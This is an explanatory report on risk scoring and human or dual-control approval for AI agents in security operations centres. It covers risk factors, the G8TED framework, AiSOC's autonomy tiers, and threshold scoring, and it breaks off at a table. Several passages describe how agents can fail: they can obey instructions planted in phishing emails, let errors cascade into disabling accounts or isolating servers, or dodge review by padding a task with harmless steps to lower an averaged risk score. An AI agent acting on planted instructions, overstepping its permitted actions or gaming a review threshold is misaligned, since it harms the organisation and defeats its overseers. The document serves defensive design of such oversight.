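# Action-risk models and dual-control approval for AI agents in security operations centres

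## How security operations centres respond to attacks, and what AI agents change

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can operate other software, can now cut computers off the network, lock accounts and block traffic for a SOC. These actions can stop an attack, but they can also stop the organisation's own work if the agent is wrong. Security teams apply action-risk models to these agents. An action-risk model is a set of rules or scores that assigns a risk level to each proposed action. The level determines whether the agent may act alone, needs one person's approval, needs the agreement of two authorised people acting independently (dual control), or may not act at all.

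### From alert to containment

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides SOC work into successive stages of detection, analysis and response, and describes how analysts usually share the work. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, sort incoming alerts. Tier 2 analysts investigate the serious ones. Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for intruders who have not triggered an alert, while tier 4 manages the centre.

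Suppose a payroll clerk opens an invoice attached to an email. The attachment starts a script, which connects to an unfamiliar internet address and begins to read the part of memory where Windows holds passwords. The clerk's computer runs an endpoint detection and response (EDR) tool, software that records what programs do on a machine and lets analysts act on it remotely. The EDR tool matches the script's behaviour to a known pattern of password theft and raises an alert. Most incidents reach a security operations centre (SOC) through an automatic signal like this. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), which surveyed 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that endpoint alerts trigger a response in 86% of SOCs, and reports from users in 77%.

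The alert also reaches the security information and event management (SIEM) platform. A SIEM gathers logs from across a network and compares them with a baseline of normal activity, according to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the US agency CISA and partner agencies. In the payroll case, the SIEM links the alert to a login to the clerk's account from another country six minutes after the script ran.

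A tier 1 analyst now has to judge whether the alert is a true positive, meaning an attack is under way, or a false positive, meaning nothing is wrong. The two can look alike because attackers often use the operating system's legitimate tools, and an administrator's maintenance script may trigger the same rule as an attacker's script. Here the foreign login makes an innocent explanation unlikely, so the analyst passes the case to tier 2, where another analyst searches the mail logs and finds that eleven colleagues received the same invoice.

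To contain the attack, the tier 2 analyst isolates the clerk's computer, disables the account, blocks the internet address and deletes the invoice from all twelve mailboxes. Later, the IT department restores the computer from a clean copy. In many SOCs, one command starts most of this sequence, because a SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) connects the EDR tool, the firewall, the mail server and the account system. The platform runs a playbook, a list of steps written in advance for that kind of incident. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that 89% of respondents use EDR tools to respond to threats and 62% use SOAR platforms. Predefined playbooks, which 76% of organisations use, are the most common way to automate the path from detection to response.

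### Response actions and false alarms

A response action is a step that changes a system in order to stop or limit an attack. Deleting the invoice was therefore a response action, while searching the mail logs was not. The five actions in the payroll case are among the most common, and each causes a different kind of harm when the alert is false.

| Response action | What it stops | What it breaks if the alert was false |
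|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host: cut a computer off the network, usually keeping only its link to the EDR tool | The attacker loses remote control of the machine and cannot move from it to others. | The user cannot work. If the machine is a server, everyone who depends on it loses the service. |
| Disable a user: lock an account | The stolen password stops working, although sessions already open may need a separate command. | The person loses email, files and other systems at once. Automated jobs that run under the account fail. |
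| Block an address: make the firewall refuse traffic to and from it | Malware cannot fetch instructions from the address or send stolen data there. | Staff cannot reach a legitimate service. Unrelated websites may share the address and disappear with it. |
| Purge an email: delete a message from every mailbox that received it | Recipients who have not opened the message no longer can. Those who have opened it remain exposed. | A real invoice or contract vanishes, permanently if nobody kept a copy. |
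| Restore a machine: return it to an earlier saved state or rebuild it | The malware and the attacker's changes disappear from the machine. | The user loses work done since the last copy, and investigators lose any evidence on the machine. |

A false positive mostly wastes an analyst's time when people carry out every response, but it can cause an outage when software responds automatically. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake regular behaviour for an incident, isolate the source and disrupt a service. The guidance therefore advises organisations to get accurate alerts from a SIEM before they automate any response, and says SOAR platforms are usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team.

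Accurate alerts are hard to get because detection rules that are too lax miss real attacks, while rules that are too strict produce so many false positives that analysts overlook real cases or get to them late. This is known as alert fatigue. The agencies that issued the guidance consider too many alerts a more common problem than too few. In Lemon's survey, 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detection, up from 64% a year earlier, and 62% met them frequently or very frequently. Over the same year, the share of organisations with fully automated response fell from 16% to 13%. Another 66% had automated part of their response, and 15% had automated none. Lemon attributes the fall in full automation to caution about false positives and business impact, which is plausible, though a three-point change in a survey of this size could also be chance.

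*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey which found that 55% of alerts are not investigated or validated, and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert. The survey was by Dropzone AI, which has an interest in the finding because it sells AI for SOCs, but uninvestigated alerts are an old complaint in the field and a large part of the case for agents.

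### From playbooks to agents

A playbook sets the response steps before an incident happens. A short one might read: if the EDR tool reports password theft on a workstation with high confidence, isolate the workstation, open a ticket and page the analyst on duty. Preparing a playbook takes several kinds of staff, according to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*. Security specialists choose which parts of the response to automate, engineers design the automation, developers work out its effect on in-house products, and lawyers or risk specialists check for regulatory consequences.

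The playbook can still go wrong if a false alert triggers it or an outdated inventory lists a server as a workstation. But its reviewers can read every branch beforehand. None of the branches changes a user account, so even if the playbook runs in error, the payroll clerk can still log in from another machine.

An agent starts with a goal, a set of tools and the alert. The language model chooses a first step, perhaps a search of recent logins. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The loop continues until the model marks the task complete or reaches a limit set by the operator. Because nobody fixes the order of steps in advance, one run in the payroll case might begin with the mail logs and another with the foreign login, and one might isolate the computer before looking at the other eleven recipients. This flexibility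 lets an agent respond to an attack that fits no playbook, but it also means that the agent can make errors in sequences of steps that nobody has written or checked.

Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM agents security duality*, describe the same change across the wider field. Earlier agents relied on predefined rules and limited pattern recognition, while agents built on language models plan over many steps and call tools as they go. The researchers note that this design can turn a small fault into the failure of a whole run. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that an attacker controls an administrator's account. It then finds that the account logged in to forty servers the night before, which is normal because the account is used to install updates on them. Since the agent believes the account is compromised, it decides that all forty servers need isolating. Each later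 step is reasonable given the one before it, so a check on the reasoning at the end may miss the original mistake.

Attackers can also cause an agent to make mistakes. A SOC agent reads phishing emails, file names and web logs, and an attacker may have written some of that text. Xu and colleagues use the term "instruction boundary collapse" for the failure to separate instructions from content that an agent is only supposed to examine. For example, an email under investigation could include an instruction to close the case or to disable the account of the person who reported it. A conventional playbook does not interpret prose as instructions, so it has no comparable weakness, although an attacker who knows its trigger may be able to set it off on purpose.

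What an agent can do wrong depends on its tools and permissions. An agent with a general command for disabling accounts could disable the wrong account, or many accounts at once. A SOC can limit the possible errors by letting the agent choose only among approved playbooks, though the agent could still choose the wrong playbook, target or moment. The SOC can also make the agent stop and ask for approval. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, describes the underlying problem for red teams, which attack their own organisation to test its defences. A human tester hesitates before a destructive step, whereas "an automated process must be told to hesitate, in advance and explicitly." In that survey, 52% of red teams named preventing real damage to production systems as their top challenge with automated attacks.

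### How far SOC agents act on their own in 2026

Many security teams use AI without a defined workflow or policy for it. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined SOC workflow and 43% outside one. Bromiley, who surveyed 536 security and IT professionals, reports that 41% of organisations use generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, while 39% use it informally with no policy. That survey included only people whose organisations were using AI or planning to. The SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors of the survey, including Google, Microsoft and several security vendors.

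AI is also commonly used in incident response. In Bromiley's survey, 39% use it for automated incident response, but this figure does not separate systems that wait for approval from those that do not. Among organisations using AI for security, only 7% describe their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight.

Practitioners' trust in AI varies by task. When Bromiley asked which AI decisions they were confident in without human involvement, 49% chose classifying threats and 37% chose incident response, but only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. Any error in confirming a threat carries over into the response, so the 30% figure is probably the better guide to how far practitioners have grounds to accept unattended response.

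Their experience gives them reason for caution. In total, 63% of practitioners were troubled by significant shortcomings in AI detection and response, up from 45% in 2025. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 42% said this had happened six times or more. These figures show that errors are routine, but they do not give an error rate because they do not account for how often each team uses AI.

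The most direct evidence on how much autonomy AI has in SOCs comes from a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products. The full survey, *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), covered more than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries. When asked about AI in their own SOCs, 14% of respondents said that it can act independently, including taking some remediation actions, 70% said that it can act with human approval, and 13% said that it only recommends. Among chief information security officers, 18% reported independent action, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who work closer to the tools. The question covered AI of every kind, including older machine-learning products, so the share of SOCs in which a language-model agent acts alone may be smaller.

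Surveys of neighbouring fields give similar results. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval in IT operations generally. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, put fully autonomous deployment at 13% in a survey covering enterprise agents of all kinds, reported in The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Kelly's report gives a higher figure, with 39% of SOCs using AI for autonomous investigations, but an investigation can run from start to finish without changing any system.

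The samples and questions differ too much for the exact percentages to be reliable, but most organisations clearly require a person to approve an agent's actions. Darktrace's categories don't specify how approval works or which actions are covered. "Human approval" could mean one click by the analyst on shift or the agreement of two managers, and "some remediation actions" could mean deleting a phishing email or isolating a server. Each SOC still has to decide which actions an agent may take alone and who must agree to the rest.

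## What makes a response action risky

Most alerts already carry a severity label, which describes the incident. To decide whether a response action needs approval, a SOC also needs to know how likely the alert is to be true and how much damage the action could do. Any of these three can be high while the others are low, so a SOC that decides by severity alone will hold up some harmless actions and let some dangerous ones through.

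### Severity, confidence and action risk

Severity is how serious an incident is if the alert is true. According to lmodel's reference pages, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a shared format for security events, measures severity by the effort and expense needed to resolve the event. A "critical" event needs immediate action and is broad in scope, but the scale does not indicate which action is safe. At the "fatal" level it is too late for a remedy, so containment may achieve nothing in some of the most severe cases.

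Confidence is the likelihood that an alert is true. Query, a security data company, ties it to the accuracy of the rule that produced the alert. Splunk, which makes a SIEM, says that a low-confidence rule covers a wide range of activity and may flag harmless events. A rule labelled high severity can therefore still be wrong most of the time. Whole categories of alert can also be unreliable. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise.

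Action risk is the harm that the response itself could do. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a standard format for sharing playbooks, lets a playbook have one score for the severity of the condition it addresses and a separate score for the impact that running it might have on the organisation. A sample playbook in the standard, for finding the FuzzyPanda malware, has a severity of 70 out of 100 and an impact of 5. Its only action is to look up an internet address in the SIEM, so an agent could run it after every severe alert without approval and at worst waste a search.

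A minor alert, or no alert at all, can lead to a dangerous action. *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a framework for recording how much authority a security team gives its AI agents, describes an agent that runs monthly and turns off firewall rules that have gone unused for 90 days. No alert triggers this work, but it could break an application that depends on one of the rules. Similarly, if an agent responded to a low-severity alert about outdated software by isolating a domain controller, the server that checks logins across a Windows network, it could lock out the whole company.

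Some actions cause harm even when the alert is true. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that IT teams have been rushing to fix security flaws that AI found, and that some of the patches caused system failures. The flaws were real, so better detection would not have prevented those failures.

### Blast radius and the importance of the target

Blast radius is how many users, machines or services an action would affect if it were wrong. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating whether agents act with awareness of risk, measures scale by the number of people, files, records or services an action directly affects. It scores the intensity of harm separately. Leaked credentials are equally harmful in kind whether they reach one person or a thousand, but the scale differs.

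The number of machines a response action directly affects can be a badly misleading measure of its risk. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a SOC agent, gives the example of quarantining the only active DNS server, the machine that translates names into network addresses. The action directly affects one machine, but most software on the network then cannot find the services it needs. In this design, the agent tries each containment command on a simulated copy of the network to predict such failures. The accuracy of the predictions is limited by how well the copy records which systems depend on which.

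Counting the targets of each command separately also doesn't account for repetition. If the limit is five accounts per command, forty commands can still disable two hundred accounts. Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* points out that an agent can make the same mistake hundreds of times in minutes. One automated action can also set off playbooks that trigger further actions. Security Boulevard recommends a maximum number of actions per hour to limit the total.

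Even a correct action on one account can have wide effects. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident that Marcio Enriquez, a SANS Institute student, observed in spring 2025. After an employee entered a password on a phishing site, Microsoft Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that Defender had made these changes, so they suspected that an attacker was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership.

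The importance of a target is how much the organisation depends on it. Tier 0 assets, such as domain controllers, are the most important because most other systems depend on them. In industrial plants, physical processes can also depend on the target. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) notes that a containment action there may disconnect a sensor or stop a controller, which turns a software error into a safety incident.

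A simple rule that keeps agents away from Tier 0 assets could block an automatic response on the machine doing the most damage, because attackers seek out these assets too. According to Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025), attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and in more than 35% of cases a domain controller is the main device spreading the ransomware.

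Microsoft's products reflect this conflict. Microsoft supports automatic isolation only on workstations, where a mistake does less harm, yet for critical assets it also acts on less evidence because the target is important. It reports that in 40% of triggered incidents, weak signals were enough to justify stopping an attack once the asset's importance was taken into account. The figure comes from the vendor and includes no count of false alarms, which would be expected to increase when acting on weaker signals.

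A SOC can partly avoid the conflict by choosing a smaller action. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) explains that fully isolating a domain controller or DNS server could disrupt the business. Defender instead blocks only the network functions that the attacker is using and keeps the essential ones running.

### What undoing an action leaves unrepaired

Reversibility is how completely, quickly and easily someone can undo an action. *AURA-Eval* distinguishes technical reversibility, whether someone can restore the data, from practical reversibility, whether anyone can undo the real-world consequences. *Security Autonomy Matrix* adds timing, and counts an action as reversible if someone can undo it faster than the damage spreads. By that definition, isolating a server by mistake might be reversible at 10 a.m. but irreversible at 3 a.m., when nobody is there to notice.

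Disabling an account can cause lasting harm even though the action is easy to reverse. Microsoft's documentation states that a security team can undo every automatic action Defender takes during an attack, including this one. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners, one participant said of an accidental lockout that "it's not a big deal, the admin can unlock it the next day." Another considered automated actions too risky. Both views are reasonable, because re-enabling the account restores access but does not restore the lost day. If a payroll clerk is locked out and misses the bank's deadline, the company pays its staff late, even if an administrator unlocks the account the next morning.

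Restoring a machine gets the user working again but can destroy evidence, which Security Boulevard warns may be needed for forensics, legal proceedings or insurance. Ending a suspicious process can also destroy evidence, though on a smaller scale. A computer can restart the program but can't recover what was in the program's memory, so *Security Autonomy Matrix* classes the action as a deletion. This hardly matters for a stuck web server, but if an attacker planted the program, its memory may have been the only evidence.

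Isolating a machine disrupts its user more than ending one process does, but it keeps the machine's memory intact. Robert Enderle, an IT consultant quoted by CSO Online, contrasts isolation with pulling the power plug, which destroys that memory. Isolation is therefore the riskier choice only if the organisation values an employee's working time more than the evidence.

A purged email is recoverable as long as the mail system keeps a copy in quarantine. *Security Autonomy Matrix* still classes the purge as a deletion, because an expired or misconfigured quarantine would leave no copy. But it accepts that a working quarantine can justify giving an agent more freedom. The two positions are compatible if the SOC checks that the quarantine works instead of assuming that every purge is reversible.

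Legal duties can make a purge unacceptable even when nobody needs the message for work. A legal hold is an instruction to preserve material that may be relevant to a lawsuit or investigation, which could include a phishing email if the company later sues over stolen money. The number of mailboxes matters little, because destroying a single relevant message may breach the hold. An analyst's approval does not make the purge acceptable unless the analyst has authority to make an exception. *From Alert Overload to Automated Triage*, by the SOC automation vendor D3 Security, assigns the related task of collecting evidence for litigation to the company's lowest autonomy level, where fixed playbooks run without AI.

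Time limits help with many of these cases. If a quarantine or block expires automatically, a mistaken one ends even if nobody notices the error. But a correct isolation expires too, and unless an analyst extends it, an attacker still on the machine regains network access.

### Weak evidence and tampered input

The strength of the evidence is how well the known facts support taking this action against this target, which is a narrower question than whether the alert is true. Logs may prove that somebody stole a password without showing whose account the thief is using now. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned test of SOC agents in which alerts may be false, late or missing, as they are in real SOCs. A late alert can be true and still mislead an agent, for example if the network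 has since given the suspicious address to another employee's laptop.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender requires at least 99% confidence for containment actions. Microsoft defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, measured on production data. If that means at least 99% of detections are correct, up to ten of every thousand actions would affect a device or account that was not compromised. Isolating ten laptops by mistake would be a nuisance for a large company, but disabling ten accounts that run payment systems could be a disaster. 99% confidence may therefore be enough to isolate a laptop but too low to disable such an account.

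Tampering is a separate problem because an attacker can make weak evidence look strong. An attacker can plant instructions in logs, which is the threat that *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* addresses. An attacker can also stage suspicious behaviour to trigger an automated defence.

CSO Online describes an experiment in which Enriquez built a test network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder across several of them until Defender detected an attack with high confidence. Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and the domain became inaccessible. A higher confidence threshold might not have helped, because he designed the staged activity to raise confidence. The result also weakens the assurance that the security team can undo every action, since administrators may need the disabled accounts to do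 so.

Enriquez built the small network to test this weakness, so the experiment does not show how often such an attack would succeed in a large company. Microsoft, which declined to comment on the paper, recommends leaving automatic disruption on because even minutes of extra access can help an attacker. It says administrators can exclude particular users and devices.

### One action on three accounts

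A SOC can judge risk by the type of action or by its context. *SENTINEL-RL* classifies actions by type. It lists ending a login session as reversible and wiping data as irreversible, and it lets an agent working alone take only reversible actions. Staff can check such lists before an incident, and an attacker cannot change them by planting a false log entry. But the lists ignore whose session the agent ends, and risk can depend heavily on who is affected, as when an agent disables an account.

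Suppose the agent disables a payroll clerk's account after a login from another country, where the clerk was on holiday. One person loses access, and an administrator can restore it in minutes once the clerk calls the help desk. The agent can reasonably act alone here if the evidence is good, except perhaps on the day the payroll is due.

Now suppose the account belongs to the chief financial officer. The command and the way to undo it are the same, and it still directly affects one person. However, the lockout could delay a contract or leave the response team without someone who can authorise emergency spending. Waiting is also risky, because an intruder in that mailbox could order payments in the officer's name. The approver should therefore be easy to reach at any hour, through a channel that does not depend on the executive's email.

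Companies give software its own logins, called service accounts, so that one system can use another. Security Boulevard describes a hypothetical case in which an agent receives a high-confidence alert about an administrator's account. The agent disables the account, ends its sessions and quarantines two computers. The account turns out to be a service account behind an integration that brings in revenue, and disabling it causes an outage. If the integration passes orders to a payment provider, every purchase fails until somebody finds the cause. That could take a while, because there may be no locked-out employee to call the help desk. Re-enabling the account lets new orders through but does not bring back customers who have left.

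In the service-account case, the agent was wrong about what the account did. IBM's *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement* makes the same point about computers, using a playbook that quarantines any infected machine except a server. The playbook cannot run until it has established whether the machine is a server. *AgentSOC* (2026), another design for a SOC agent, includes business impact when it ranks containment options. That ranking depends on accurate records, so AgentSOC would rate containing a mislabelled service account as no riskier than containing the clerk's account.

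Context can also suggest a less disruptive version of the action. Defender can "contain" a user, which blocks the account on protected devices but does not disable it in the company's login system. For a service account, that might stop the attacker and leave the integration running, if the integration does not pass through those devices.

Classifying risk by action type and by context works best when the two are combined. The type of action can set a default restriction that applies when records are missing or wrong, and context can then tighten it. Loosening the default based on context is riskier because the agent's freedom then depends on the information most likely to be out of date.

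### The G8TED framework

The G8TED framework (pronounced "gated") combines both approaches for SOC actions (Kapoor, *G8TED Framework*, December 2025). It starts from typed actions, which are standard names for changes to a system. For example, `identity.disable_user` means disabling an account in whichever product the organisation uses, so one rule can cover several tools.

Each proposed action receives one of four outcomes. "Allow" lets it run, "require approval" holds it for a person, "deny" blocks it, and "shadow only" records what the software would have done without changing anything. *What G8TED is (and isn't)* (Kapoor, 2025) advises teams to set a default outcome for each type of action and each tier of target, and to override it where a "Risk Reason" applies. A Risk Reason is a standard label for why an action may need stricter control in its current context.

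Kapoor lists 14 Risk Reasons, and a starter table gives default outcomes for seven of them. The reasons appear in a single list but describe four different things.

| What it describes | Risk Reason | Meaning | Starter outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action or target | High blast radius | The action affects many accounts, machines, mailboxes or systems. | Require approval |
| Action or target | Irreversible or costly to reverse | Undoing it is hard, slow or incomplete. | None given |
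| Action or target | Tier 0 or VIP impact | It could affect privileged accounts, executives or critical assets. | Require approval |
| Action or target | Tool scope mismatch | It reaches further than the case warrants. | Require approval, or deny if the scope is forbidden |
| Evidence | Weak attribution | It is unclear who or what is responsible. | None given |
| Evidence | Incomplete evidence | Required logs or other records are missing. | Shadow only |
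| Evidence | Automation input tampering | Someone may have manipulated the input. | Deny |
| Evidence | Safety model uncertainty | The agent is unsure, contradicts itself or cannot justify its steps. | Shadow only |
| Attack | Potential data exfiltration | Data loss or extortion is possible. | None given |
| Attack | Privilege escalation suspected | Someone may be expanding or abusing access. | None given |
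| Attack | Lateral movement suspected | The attack may be spreading between systems. | None given |
| Rules and people | Active incident war room | The action conflicts with the team in command of the incident. | None given |
| Rules and people | Policy exception required | The action needs an exception to normal policy. | None given |
| Rules and people | Compliance or legal hold | The action may break a retention duty or legal hold. | Deny, or require approval with an explicit exception |

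Further investigation can remove reasons for risk that concern the evidence, but not those that concern the action itself. In Kapoor's example of disabling a user after a suspicious login, weak attribution applies only until analysts confirm the attack. More evidence does not make a purge of 5,000 mailboxes smaller, so the agent has to narrow the purge or someone has to accept its size. The starter table broadly reflects this difference by sending large actions to an approver and holding back those with poor evidence.

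Withholding an action can also be dangerous. Intruders often delete logs, so incomplete evidence can be a sign of an attack. Under the starter table, an agent with incomplete evidence records its proposal and does nothing, and the table does not require it to alert anyone. An attacker who knows about the "deny" outcome for tampering could also plant an obvious false instruction in a log to stop the automated response. A SOC that adopts these defaults should at least page an analyst whenever one of them blocks a containment action.

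It is less clear whether the three reasons that describe the attack call for stricter control. Suspected lateral movement could justify faster action, because it makes waiting more dangerous without making a mistaken response any worse. A team might still want a person involved, for instance to coordinate the containment of several machines at once. Under Kapoor's definition, all 14 reasons are possible grounds for stricter control, but the starter table gives no outcome for these three, so each team has to decide how to treat them.

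The table also has no entry for irreversible actions, although Kapoor advises teams to automate low-risk, reversible actions first. It doesn't rank the reasons when several apply, either. In Kapoor's second example, a bulk purge of phishing emails has both a high blast radius and a possible legal hold. The example's likely outcome is approval, but the table's first choice for a legal hold is denial. A team would need to settle such conflicts in advance, most safely by applying the strictest outcome.

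Kapoor is also building Neodyne Gateway, a product that enforces G8TED between agents and security tools, and has invited organisations to help pilot it. G8TED's *Safe SOC Autonomy* calls the framework vendor-neutral and says organisations can use it without the product, but Kapoor still has a commercial interest in the framework's adoption. Kapoor supports the list of reasons with observations of security teams, not test results. The list is a useful checklist, but there is no evidence yet that checking all 14 reasons catches more bad actions than checking a shorter list would.

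G8TED also has only one outcome that involves approval. A team that wants one analyst to approve isolating a laptop, but two people to approve isolating a domain controller, has to write that rule itself.

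## How risk factors become an approval level

A SOC needs a rule that turns facts about an action, such as whether it affects a critical server and how hard it is to undo, into an approval level. Some systems look the action up in a table. Others calculate a risk score and compare it with a threshold, or use a formula in which trust in the agent offsets the risk of the action. The same request can run immediately under one rule but have to wait for a person under another.

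### Looking up the action in a table

*L0–L4 Automation Maturity* describes the lookup table in AiSOC, an open-source platform whose AI agents investigate alerts and propose responses. The table gives each type of action one of five blast-radius classes: MINIMAL, LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL. The organisation chooses an autonomy tier from L0 to L4, which determines which classes of action an agent may carry out alone. All other actions wait in a queue for a person.

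| Tier | Classes that run without approval | Actions the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Observe | None | None |
| L1 Notify | MINIMAL | Post a chat message, open a ticket, search the SIEM |
| L2 Contain | MINIMAL and LOW | Quarantine a file, run an antivirus scan |
| L3 Remediate | MINIMAL, LOW and MEDIUM | Block an IP address, end a process, reset a password |
| L4 Automate | As L3, plus HIGH actions on a whitelist | Isolate a host, disable a user, suspend a session, run a script |

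AiSOC's gate, which is ordinary software and not a language model, checks each proposed action in a fixed order:

1. The gate looks for an override that the organisation has set for this type of action. A "block" override stops the action, and a "force auto" override lets it run whatever the tier.
2. If the action is HIGH and the tier is L4, the gate looks for a whitelist entry that matches the type of action and, where the entry names one, the target. Without a match, the action joins the queue.
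3. In all other cases, the gate compares the action's class with the tier and either runs the action or queues it.

Suppose an agent asks to isolate a payroll clerk's computer and no override applies. Isolating a host is a HIGH action, so at L2 the request waits for a person. It also waits at L3, although the agent can block addresses and reset passwords without approval at that level. At L4 the gate checks the whitelist. If the organisation has pre-approved isolation for workstations with a certain tag, and the clerk's computer has that tag, the agent isolates it immediately. A request to isolate a domain controller would not match such an entry, so it would wait for a person.

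The target therefore affects the outcome only at L4. Below that level, a request to act on a laptop and one to act on a domain controller are both rated HIGH and enter the same queue.

The "force auto" override is a weak point. The documentation describes it as applying to a type of action, and the gate checks it before the whitelist. So an organisation that forced host isolation to run automatically would let the agent isolate any machine, including a domain controller. Teams are likely to use these overrides, because the documentation recommends them for moving to L3 one type of action at a time. AWS's guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, advises against approvals this broad because they remove human oversight from a whole class of operations. An override is easier to justify for ending a process than for isolating a host.

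The CRITICAL class contains no actions yet, so the table has no level above ordinary approval. AiSOC's developers reserve the class for future actions such as replacing credentials in bulk or cutting off a whole region's traffic, which would need a separate approval even at L4. A SOC could use it to require two people to approve isolating a domain controller, but would first have to make an action's class depend on its target.

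According to the documentation, most organisations that used version 8.0 in production ran it at L2 with a few L3 exceptions, and a small number of pilots isolated tagged hosts automatically. The project has since become more explicit about human approval, and version 23.7 requires a person to approve any action in an outside vendor's product unless the organisation has granted autonomy for that kind of action. There is little evidence on whether the classes are right. AiSOC's public benchmark tests the fixed software underneath the agents, and its developers say it does not measure how live agents perform.

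D3 Security's *What Is Command-Risk Tagging?* recommends that the vendor fill in the table by attaching an approval requirement to every action in its catalogue of more than 800 integrations. D3 argues that settings maintained by hand drift, and that "the thousandth action gets the default nobody reviewed." Drift is a real problem, but D3 sells such a catalogue, and no vendor can know which of a customer's accounts runs the payment system. The vendor's tag is more useful as a minimum requirement that the customer can tighten.

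The entries in a table can also depend on one another. Trend Micro lets the staff of its managed security service copy the memory of a running process without the customer's approval. But they need a remote session on the machine to do it, and the customer must approve that session unless it has turned on automatic approval.

### Scoring the request against a threshold

A table has no entry for a task that nobody foresaw. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes a design for such tasks. The agent submits its goal to a separate language model, the judge, which works out the tools and permissions the task requires. Each tool already has a risk score, which can come from the organisation's asset records or a manual assessment. The judge combines these scores into a risk score for the whole task and estimates its own uncertainty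 on a scale from 0 to 1. If either number exceeds its threshold, a person decides whether the agent may proceed. Otherwise, the system grants the agent temporary permission.

In the researchers' main example, an agent detects a new kind of attack on a production database. It asks to isolate the database, copy its outgoing traffic to a safe environment for analysis, and build a replacement from the latest backup. Changing a firewall rule has a risk score of 9.5 out of 10, and restoring from a backup has 7.0. The judge takes the higher score:

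max(9.5, 7.0) = 9.5

This exceeds the threshold of 8.0, so the request goes to a security analyst. The judge's uncertainty of 0.75 is also above its threshold of 0.6, which alone would have sent the request to an analyst. In another example, a business agent wants to read the day's sales leads (3.0) and post a count in a chat channel (2.0). The task's risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the agent proceeds without approval.

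Fleming and colleagues suggest the maximum as a simple and conservative choice but also allow a weighted sum. The method can change the decision. The table below applies three methods to their two examples and two invented tasks, all with a threshold of 8.0. Tasks with scores in bold would go to a person.

| Task | Tool scores | Maximum | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate and restore the database | 9.5, 7.0 | **9.5** | **8.25** | **16.5** |
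| The same task, plus two log searches (invented) | 9.5, 7.0, 2.0, 2.0 | **9.5** | 5.1 | **20.5** |
| Count the sales leads | 3.0, 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Five log searches (invented) | 2.0 each | 2.0 | 2.0 | **10.0** |

Averaging is the worst of these methods for a security control. Adding two harmless log searches reduces the average from 8.25 to 5.1, although the agent still changes the firewall. An agent could therefore escape review by accident because it investigates thoroughly, and an attacker who controlled the agent could add harmless searches to avoid review.

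A sum does not have this flaw, but it sends a task of five harmless searches to a person for approval. A higher threshold would fix that case but let through some tasks with a single dangerous step. Adding scores is also correct only if they measure amounts of harm, such as expected loss in dollars. These scores are judgements on a scale from 0 to 10, so there is no reason to think that five searches at 2.0 are worse than one firewall change at 9.5.

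Taking the maximum score requires only a correct ranking of the tools and a sensible threshold, so it is the safest of these methods when the scores are rough. Its weakness is that it ignores the number of actions. One firewall change and thirty firewall changes both score 9.5, which does no harm here because both go to a person. But thirty actions that score 7.0 each would all pass without human approval.

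With a threshold of 8.0, an agent with low uncertainty could restore a database from a backup without approval. If it restored over the live database, it could erase the latest records. Fleming and colleagues chose 8.0 and 0.6 to illustrate the method and did not derive them from data. They worked through the two examples but did not test the system.

The uncertainty estimate is harder to rely on than the risk score. The researchers suggest running the judge several times, or asking several models, and measuring how much the answers differ. This could reveal that a task is ambiguous, but not that all the answers share a mistake, for example because every model read the same false log entry. The researchers leave it to future work to check whether the judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

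### Trading risk against trust

In the two designs above, the risk limit stays the same until somebody changes a setting. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, instead let an agent's autonomy increase continuously as analysts come to trust it. They calculate autonomy (A) from the complexity of the task (C), its risk (R) and the analysts' trust in the AI (T), all on a scale from 0 to 1:

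A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Complexity and risk reduce autonomy, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each counts. Trust makes the reduction smaller. The result corresponds to one of five levels.

| Level | A | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|
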